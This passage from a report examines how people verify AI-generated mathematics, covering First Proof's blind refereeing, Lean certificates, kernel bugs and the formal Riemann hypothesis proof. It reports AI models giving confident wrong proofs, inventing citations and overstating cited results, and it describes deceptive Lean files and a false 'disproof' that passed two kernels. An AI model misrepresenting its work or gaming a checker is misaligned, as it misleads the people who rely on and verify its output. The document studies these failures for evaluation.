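| 0.80 | 147 points, 50 votes | 28 points, 1,250 votes |

A site with millions of votes can therefore detect a large gain that no single user would notice, provided its users have some discrimination and compare the new model with the old one on hard questions often enough. If discrimination is 0.20 and one prompt in five is hard, a very large improvement in accuracy adds only seven points, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the next model in November 2026.

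Something like this may have happened with Claude. On the quantum field theory questions described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6. On Arena, Opus 5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by four points, which corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes. Even if every user asked such questions and had a discrimination of 0.20, the formula predicts a lead of only nine points. If one prompt in five were that hard, the predicted lead would be two points. The four-point lead is therefore compatible with a large improvement in physics, but it could equally come from something users noticed in everyday chat.

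Small differences in style can hide gains of this size. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate, a model would lose a seven-point lead in uncorrected ratings if its answers were shorter by a sixth of a standard deviation. Where voters tend to prefer the worse answer, additional votes only increase statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

Better-informed votes help far more than more votes do. In the table, 50 votes from specialists on hard prompts are as useful as 320,000 votes on ordinary prompts from people with a discrimination of 0.05. Arena can select hard prompts automatically, but it is much harder to confirm that an anonymous voter has the training to judge the answers.

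## Blind refereeing by specialists

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, recruited about 30 specialists in June and October 2026 to judge AI-written proofs. It did not tell them which systems wrote the proofs, and it published their reports. Those reports are probably the best public record of what it takes to judge a research-level answer.

### Three batches of unpublished problems

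The project began in February with a looser experiment. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. They had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less for each. They put encrypted solutions online and gave everyone about a week to try the questions with AI.

Their own tests used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. On the sixth, ChatGPT said it couldn't answer, while Gemini offered a proof that became very vague towards the end. The solution to the tenth was better than the author's because it needed less computation. Its main idea was in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited.

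OpenAI tried the problems with an unreleased model and some feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five and withdrew the attempt at problem 2. The OpenAI researcher James Lee said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the staff. OpenAI still stood by its solutions to both. Problem 2 is about representation theory, a different field. One case proves little, but this is what we would expect if even strong mathematicians judge less reliably outside their own area.

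The second batch, in June, was much more formal. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. As *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and received 39 solutions. They replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and sent each solution to two or three referees. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution one of four grades.

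| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | The few errors are easy to correct, or only the writing or citations are poor | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two grades counted as passes, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. Referees who were unsure about an error had to ask themselves whether they were so confident that a mathematician from the field could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

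A referee therefore has to spot a gap and also know how hard it would be to fill. In two of the solutions, a non-specialist would have seen only an unexplained step. In one, a solution to problem 2, a referee found that the unclear step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed. In the other, a solution to problem 8, the AI presented a claim as a known fact and cited sources that didn't support it. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they agreed that proving it would take substantial work, and the solution failed.

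The editors decided that ProofCouncil's answers to six of the ten problems passed. ProofCouncil is a *harness*, meaning software that calls AI models many times and has them check each other's work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each had five passing answers, and a harness from Princeton had one. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

Other sources give slightly different numbers. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits ProofCouncil with "six or seven" and ChatGPT with "four to five", because some answers were on the threshold for minor revisions. Server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, though the organisers thought its solution would plausibly have been graded essentially flawless. Their October press release implies a total of seven for ProofCouncil, which presumably includes problem 6.

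For the third batch, in October, the referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and graded exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Wrong proofs could score below zero, while blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains. Under the full penalty of −1, a system should submit a proof only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. A proof passed if its average score was at least 0.5. The table shows the results, which *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also lists.

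| System | Main model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports major errors in every solution from Humanize. Even though wrong proofs were penalized and Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, only three of the five proofs it submitted passed, so someone who trusted all five would have been wrong about two of them.

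Every problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system, compared with seven in June and two in the organisers' own tests in February. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches, since both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems, the rise from five passes for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven for GPT-6 Astra could also easily be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the whole change since February, especially as the organisers raised the maximum length of the human proofs from five pages to eight and then twelve. But a reader who couldn't check the proofs would have seen a confident proof for every problem in February, and would have had little reason to think October's were any better.

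### What the errors look like

Referees in the second batch often found that the AI had worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was mostly clear, and it treated the easy material at length. But it covered the most crucial step in one vague paragraph, which appealed to "standard arguments" that weren't sufficient and cited important works that had nothing to do with the claim. Most of such a proof is careful, correct mathematics, so readers will notice the problem only if they know which step needed the most detail.

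Some of the citations were invented. For problem 4, ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such statement. A patient non-specialist might have caught this by looking up the proposition. Problem 3 was harder to check. ChatGPT's proof relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works it cited. The referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would amount to a form of an unproved conjecture. Someone who didn't know the conjecture might have assumed the lemma was standard and the citation merely careless.

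In other cases the AI overstates a real result it cites, or makes a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports both patterns from the first batch. "The models are not very honest," said Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who contrasted them with students, who make errors without trying to. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said a checker is tempted to think that "no human who would know what all these words mean" could make such a mistake. Mathematicians can normally infer from correct use of advanced vocabulary that a writer understands the subject, but that inference is unreliable with AI.

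The quality of the writing wasn't a good guide to correctness either. The lucid solution to problem 8 failed. A solution to problem 7 passed, although one referee called it the most poorly written of the four and the referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards. In the third batch, ProofCouncil passed on nine problems, yet a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

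Non-specialists could still have caught some of the failures. Princeton's solution to problem 4 opened with two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. Scaling every side of the boxes by a factor $c$ multiplies the left-hand sides by $c^4$ and the right-hand sides by $c^5$, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. A physicist who routinely checks units might have noticed this without knowing the field.

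At least five of the AI's 22 failing solutions included a statement that the proof was incomplete. Someone who understood none of the mathematics would have accepted about 77% of the wrong solutions and nearly all the correct ones by rejecting only those five. That gives a discrimination of about 0.2, similar to what non-specialists achieved in the experiments on exam questions. But it depends entirely on those statements, so it would disappear if a model stopped including them.

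### One rejected proof, step by step

Problem 5 of the second batch is about a string fixed at both ends. The string tends to straighten, random noise shakes it at every point, and it gets an upward kick wherever its height is exactly zero. It never settles into one shape, but it can have an *invariant measure*. This is a probability distribution over shapes such that, if the starting shape is drawn from it, the shape at every later time has the same distribution. The problem was to prove or disprove that there is at most one invariant measure.

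ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted what it presented as a complete proof that there is only one. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. At least one long-run pattern exists. This part was correct, although it was already known.
2. Whatever shape the string starts from, it has no chance of reaching any set of shapes that the known pattern gives zero probability. For this, ChatGPT cited a published result.
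3. A second, separate pattern would have to live on such a set of shapes, so there can't be one.

The error is in the second step. The proof needs the cited result to hold everywhere, but it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as the exceptional starting shapes have zero probability under the known pattern.

A much simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. It starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0, it stays at 0. Otherwise, the process replaces it at every step with a new random number from the same range. A random number from the range has zero probability of being exactly 0, so almost every start leads to the same even spread of numbers. But the process also has a second long-run pattern, staying at 0 forever, which occurs only when the process starts at 0. A result that allows exceptions therefore can't rule out a second pattern, and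 the problem was to rule one out.

Nothing in step 2 looks suspicious. ChatGPT even called this property the "key point" of the argument. A careful outsider could look up the cited result and find the word "almost", but might well read on, because the difference between "almost everywhere" and "everywhere" is harmless in much of probability theory. A specialist has reason to doubt that a one-line citation could remove the difficulty. An earlier paper on this equation had said that a closely related property seemed out of reach, and the people who posed the problem had needed four to five weeks to find a way around it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". All three referees recommended rejection.

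ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem also relied on a property of this kind, but proved it. Its first lemma limited the combined effect of the upward kicks, and the rest followed by a classical route. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless and called it novel. The wrong proof had made clear which point was crucial, but the referees complained that this one should have explained the lemma's importance before proving it.

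Some errors are obvious to anyone once they have been found. In the first batch, Abouzaid's own question was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. An AI-written proof smoothed it near each corner and along each edge, then joined the pieces. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, because the proof never discussed whether the choices at the corners were compatible with those along the edges, but locating it took a careful reading of pages of symplectic geometry. The proof assumed that one could surround the edges and the corners with regions that don't overlap. But every edge ends at a corner, so any region around the whole edge overlaps any region around that corner.

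### The work behind a verdict

Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the second batch's 39 solutions, which comes to about a day and a half of a specialist's time per solution. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117, or about $12 per solution. By October, running GPT-6 Astra on ten problems cost $36, and grading again took 30 specialists two days. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of the second batch. Another organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

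People can still usually check these proofs much faster than they can find them. The mathematicians who wrote problem 6 had worked on it for four to five months in total, and those who wrote problem 5 for several weeks. But a machine can now generate a proof for a few dollars, and a person still has to verify it. AI checkers could take over some of this work, but the ones researchers have tried on First Proof solutions missed many of the errors.

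Few people are qualified to do the checking. The organisers asked each problem's authors to suggest referees and needed several rounds of invitations to find three per problem. One referee wrote that a solution to problem 10, on operator algebras, was hard to understand for anyone but the limited number of experts in the area, and that one of them would need two days to a week to fix it. For problem 2, several solutions closely followed a proof by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting him. One referee, who the organisers say can be identified from the review, found it "pretty shocking" that an AI had cited other papers on the topic but not the referee's own.

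### How far specialists agree

Referees of the second batch mostly agreed. Barkallah and colleagues set aside the Princeton system, whose proofs each had many errors, and found that the referees were unanimous on 16 of the remaining 29 solutions, judging 13 to be failures and three essentially flawless.

That count understates agreement because it leaves out solutions that every referee thought needed minor revisions. The published summaries describe at least six of those, bringing the total to at least 22 of 29. The 13 failures were the only failures among these systems, so it seems that no referee passed a solution that the editors failed, although referees argued over whether one solution deserved rejection or major revisions. Some of the other differences were also small. For problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions,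 mainly to the wording.

However, these verdicts weren't fully independent. The referees were in the same building and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, though the organisers told them to make their own judgments. A better test is whether a separate panel reaches the same conclusions.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, recruited a panel of ten mathematicians. At least three graded each problem, working independently and without knowing which system had written which solution. On the second batch, this panel passed seven solutions from ProofCouncil, three from UCLA, three from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and one from Princeton. First Proof's panel had passed five each from UCLA and ChatGPT. The two panels must therefore have disagreed about at least four of the 20 solutions from those two systems, and about more if some disagreements cancelled out in the totals. Zhao and colleagues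 had built a competing system, which their panel ranked first, but the blind grading makes it unlikely that this explains the difference. It seems likelier that the panels drew the line between minor and major revisions differently.

The same researchers also had specialists grade solutions to the first batch, and counted a verdict only if it was unanimous. The specialists judged three of OpenAI's ten solutions correct and three incorrect, and reached no unanimous verdict on the other four. They unanimously judged all 20 solutions from two general-purpose research tools incorrect. Specialists apparently agree easily about bad proofs but disagree more about proofs good enough to need careful reading, which will become more common as models improve.

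Mathematicians can disagree even about elementary proofs. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were substantially divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who had accepted it usually didn't change their minds after seeing an objection other mathematicians had raised. So some of the disagreement was about how much a proof has to spell out, rather than about overlooked mistakes. First Proof's rule about minor revisions is meant to settle that question in advance, but each referee still has to decide what counts as an easy fix.

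Specialists can also agree and be wrong. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs, though most people assume refereeing guarantees it. Authors miss errors in their own work too. A later note on an algebraic surfaces paper collected by Barkallah and colleagues reports that the proof of a lemma is incorrect, so it is unknown whether the main result is true. This is probably less of a problem for First Proof, because its solutions are short and its referees knew they were looking for mistakes.

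Referees' mistakes matter a great deal to someone who wants to rely on a particular proof, but much less to someone who wants to know whether AI is improving. Suppose that referees accept 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If they accept 20% of one system's proofs and 90% of a later system's, correcting for these error rates gives estimates that about 12% and 94% of the proofs are correct. The improvement would be slightly larger than the difference in acceptance rates.

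## Checks that need little or no expertise

Specialists spent about a day and a half judging each solution in First Proof's second batch. Some other AI results come with certificates that anyone can check in a few seconds.

The simplest cases come from factoring. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, published a series of very large numbers and challenged people to find the two primes that multiply to make each one. RSA encryption relies on this being hard. From 2020 until September 2026, the public record was 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 260-digit (862-bit) RSA-260, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents, Devin for Lu and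 Claude for Weis.

Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists the two factors, which have 135 digits each. They end in 557,919 and 513,489, and a calculator gives

$$557{,}919 \times 513{,}489 = 286{,}485{,}269{,}391.$$

RSA-896 also ends in 269,391. A forger could easily match those six digits but not all 270, which free software can check instantly by multiplying the full numbers. It also matters that RSA Laboratories chose the number years ago, because anyone can produce a 270-digit number with known factors by multiplying two large primes.

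Multiplying the factors doesn't show how anyone found them. Writing in Scientific American, Hall asked whether the RSA-260 record had really needed only "good old pencil and paper", as a viral post suggested (*What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors for RSA-896, and that the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's records as faster engineering, not a mathematical breakthrough, and estimates that RSA-2048, a common size in practice, is about 35 billion times harder. So a non-specialist can be certain that the number has been factored, but needs other evidence to decide how much credit AI deserves.

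### Puzzles an ordinary adult can solve

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things, as Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026*. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%.

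| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize and Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal reports the 100% figure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in November.

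Anyone who plays one of these games can see what the model had to do and whether it succeeded. Interpreting the scores takes more knowledge, because the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while OpenAI's setup is tailored to its own models. A newspaper reader who saw only "100%" would not know that the score depends on the setup, though the rise since March is very large on either figure.

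ARC-AGI-3 also tests things most adults can do, so it doesn't show whether a model has improved at chemistry. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Models can also saturate a test like ARC-AGI-3, and testers would then have to find something else that people can do and models can't.

### How a proof assistant works

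Proof assistants extend easy checking to some of the hardest questions that AI has answered. They rely on a definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago (Nesterov 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". Mathematicians don't write their papers this way because the proofs would be far too long, but a computer can handle the length.

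With Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, the process goes like this:

1. **Definitions.** Somebody defines every object the theorem mentions. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 of them and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
2. **Formal statement.** Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language, using those definitions.
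3. **Proof.** A person or an AI writes a proof, and Lean expands it into a version with every logical step spelled out.
4. **Kernel.** A small program, the kernel, checks each step. The AI that wrote the proof can be as unreliable as it likes, since the kernel should reject any bad step.
5. **Axioms.** Lean prints a list of the assumptions behind the proof. Most proofs use only three standard ones. If the author has added another, or left a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry", it appears on the list.

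A complete theorem can fit on one line:

```
theorem honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is just `rfl`, which works because both sides come out the same when Lean computes them. Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem strange : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

By default, Lean treats 2 and 3 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the line for ordinary arithmetic would think Lean had proved something false.

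Definitions can mislead in the same way. If somebody defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, but forgets to exclude 1, Lean will accept a proof that 1 is prime. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six deceptive files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The list of axioms exposed two of the tricks, and a third relied on skipping the kernel. The other three passed every automated check, and only someone who read the statements and definitions would have caught them.

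Some mistakes in a statement make it harder to prove. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version that allows any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false and nobody can prove it.

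A successful proof is some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because many careless mistakes would have made the statement false and so impossible to prove. Mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed. The evidence is also weaker if the author, or the author's AI, could keep adjusting the statement until a proof went through.

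### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. The conjecture says that every whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

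The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Nanoda had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported. Its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, but the week-old version of Nanoda that accepted the disproof didn't include it.

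People disagree about what this means for the value of a second kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that getting the false proof past both kernels had required two separate bugs, and that the current version of Nanoda would have caught it. Both points seem right, and a false proof is less likely to get past every kernel when more kernels check it.

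Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under heavy human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee depends partly on that kernel. Anyone who worries about an AI checking its own work can also use Nanoda.

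### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, written with Claude, that prove the Riemann hypothesis. The note doesn't contain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* explains that Alpöge left it out because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced their "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

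The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written $\zeta(s)$, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib's formal statement amounts to this:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \neq 1 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \ \text{ then } \ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In words, every zero of the function lies on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. Alpöge did not write this statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A journal accepted that paper in June 2025, well over a year before the proof appeared.

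The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because people checked the statement carefully. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so it assigns one there. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement didn't exclude this point. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the early version was harmless, but the current one excludes the point anyway.

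The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people confirmed after the release, following four tests that Buzzard had published eight days before it:

- The formal statement is the right one. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had done this and obtained the same raw proof.
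- The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other kernels accepted it. They ran on an exported copy that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the original files.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, logs such checks and gives instructions for repeating them. The fastest takes under four minutes on a powerful machine with about 50 GB of memory. Someone who knows no number theory could rent a computer and run it, but they might still misread the results. For example, the log records that older versions of two kernels "declined" the proof. This meant that those versions didn't support one kind of definition the proof uses, not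 that they rejected it. A newer version of the con-leche kernel accepted the proof.

Sutherland also linked the result to equivalent statements that don't mention the zeta function. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, needs only school arithmetic and logarithms. Let $\sigma(n)$ be the sum of the divisors of $n$, and let $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

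$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$$

for every positive whole number $n$. For $n = 12$, the left side is $1+2+3+4+6+12 = 28$ and the right side is about 28.3. A reader can try other numbers with a calculator. No amount of this proves the hypothesis, but it does show a non-specialist what the proof established.

A non-specialist who accepts the proof still depends on the people who vetted the definition of the zeta function, wrote the kernels and reported running them. But this is far safer than trusting a fluent page of mathematics, because many people with no connection to Anthropic would be able to see a mistake in any of these steps. The problem's fame probably helped too. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that the kernel would have returned the same result for an unknown author, but dozens of people might not have lent their computers overnight.

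Certificates like this used to take a great deal of human work. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. If that becomes routine, non-specialists may be able to confirm many more mathematical results than when people had to write the formal proofs themselves.

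### Hundreds of results at once

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because experts had agreed on a short formal statement beforehand. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more typical. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*, and Xena returned to it in November.

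| | 10 October | 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Results with Lean proofs | 42% had a complete certificate | About 45% of papers had some Lean code |
| Formal statements checked | Nobody had confirmed that they matched the originals | Many still unchecked |
| Withdrawn | 3 | 3 |
| Repaired | 14 | No figure given |

The three papers OpenAI withdrew had a sign error, and none came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Few people can have read many of the remaining papers closely in a month, so the low number of withdrawals doesn't mean that those papers are correct.

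A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. A non-specialist who assumed that any Lean code proved the main result would therefore have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining checks would fail.

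Suppose instead that a reader accepts only the 42% of results with complete certificates, that all the formal statements are correct, and that nearly all the other results are correct too. The reader then accepts about 42% of the correct results and almost no wrong ones, a discrimination of about 0.4. That is well above what unaided non-specialists achieve on unfamiliar questions. The main drawback is that the reader rejects most of the correct results.

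Some statements are much easier to check than others. One of the October results is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging. The full Riemann hypothesis, proved six weeks later, implies this result. By contrast, in October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Judging that statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

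Even when the statement is right, a certificate covers only the Lean proof, not the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean and written proofs of OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow and found that they do not correspond. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

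This matters a great deal to somebody who wants to learn from the written proof, which may contain errors that aren't in the Lean proof. Somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has much less reason to care, since any valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough. People can still agree on a particular statement, especially one of nine lines, despite the general impossibility result.

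Some Lean experts worry about the rush to formalise mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but argue that formalising mathematics badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### True, but is it important?

A certificate doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release appears to settle 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but an AI produced that ranking. A non-specialist has no better way to judge the ranking than to ask a mathematician.

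Famous problems help non-specialists judge expert work. Most people can't follow a Fields medallist's work, but many have heard of Fermat's Last Theorem. Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, argues in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that such problems let outsiders recognize mathematicians' skill. They also let outsiders see progress in AI. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted the famous problems solved each year, using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three a year, none solved with AI. In 2026 there were 13, all solved with AI, though three were claims that Wikipedia had not yet listed.

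Anyone can make that count without understanding the proofs. It is a crude measure because it gives every problem equal weight and relies on Wikipedia's editors to decide which problems are famous and which are solved. But experts chose these problems long before AI could solve them, and had failed to solve them, so the jump is hard to explain as a change in what people find impressive.

Many mathematicians object to this use of their problems. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and almost five thousand mathematicians had signed it by the time Goedecke wrote about it. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the subject. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required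 a new idea, so the solution was evidence that the idea was good. Goedecke finds it unclear whether AI's solutions lack new ideas. If they do, an outsider who counts solved problems will overestimate how much mathematics has advanced.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can go through it alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines. According to Pagel, Alpöge estimated that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages.

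Little has changed for non-specialists, though. Few people can check Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so almost everyone who believes the theorem takes it on trust. De Toffoli and Duede describe a loss for mathematicians, and it may be temporary. Within five days of the Riemann release, someone had posted a rewrite of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. The first guides for human readers soon followed, although one 265-page guide still assumes thirteen steps of the central argument without proof.

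Other mathematicians welcome the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford compares excluding AI to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value the process of finding one. He also observes that mathematicians prized old, hard problems above almost everything else until AI began to solve them. But his argument is strongest for proofs that people can read and build on, and they can't yet do that with the Riemann proof.

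Critics and enthusiasts largely agree that AI has become better at mathematics, even though they disagree about what mathematics is for. A non-specialist can therefore rely on either side about whether AI has improved.

### Fields with no checker

No tool like Lean can check the answers to most expert-level questions. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of work with GPT-6 Astra. A proof assistant might one day confirm that the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but only observations could show whether gravity works that way. Lean also could not have settled whether neutron scattering can reveal the pairing symmetry of cuprates, which NotebookLM got wrong, because the answer depends on what the instrument measures.

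*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that in medicine and the social sciences, a computer can rerun an analysis if the researchers publish their data. Rerunning the analysis will catch arithmetic errors, but it won't show whether a questionnaire measured what it was meant to measure or whether a doctor's decision was wise. A biologist can test an AI's prediction in the laboratory, and a trial can test a treatment, but both may take years and specialists have to interpret the results.

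Like Karpathy and Wei, Marcus expects AI to do best in fields where its answers can be verified. Progress that outsiders can confirm is therefore probably faster than progress elsewhere. Someone who has multiplied the factors of RSA-896 and rerun the Riemann check still knows very little about whether this year's models read biopsy reports better than last year's.

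## Case reports of people misjudging AI answers in science and mathematics
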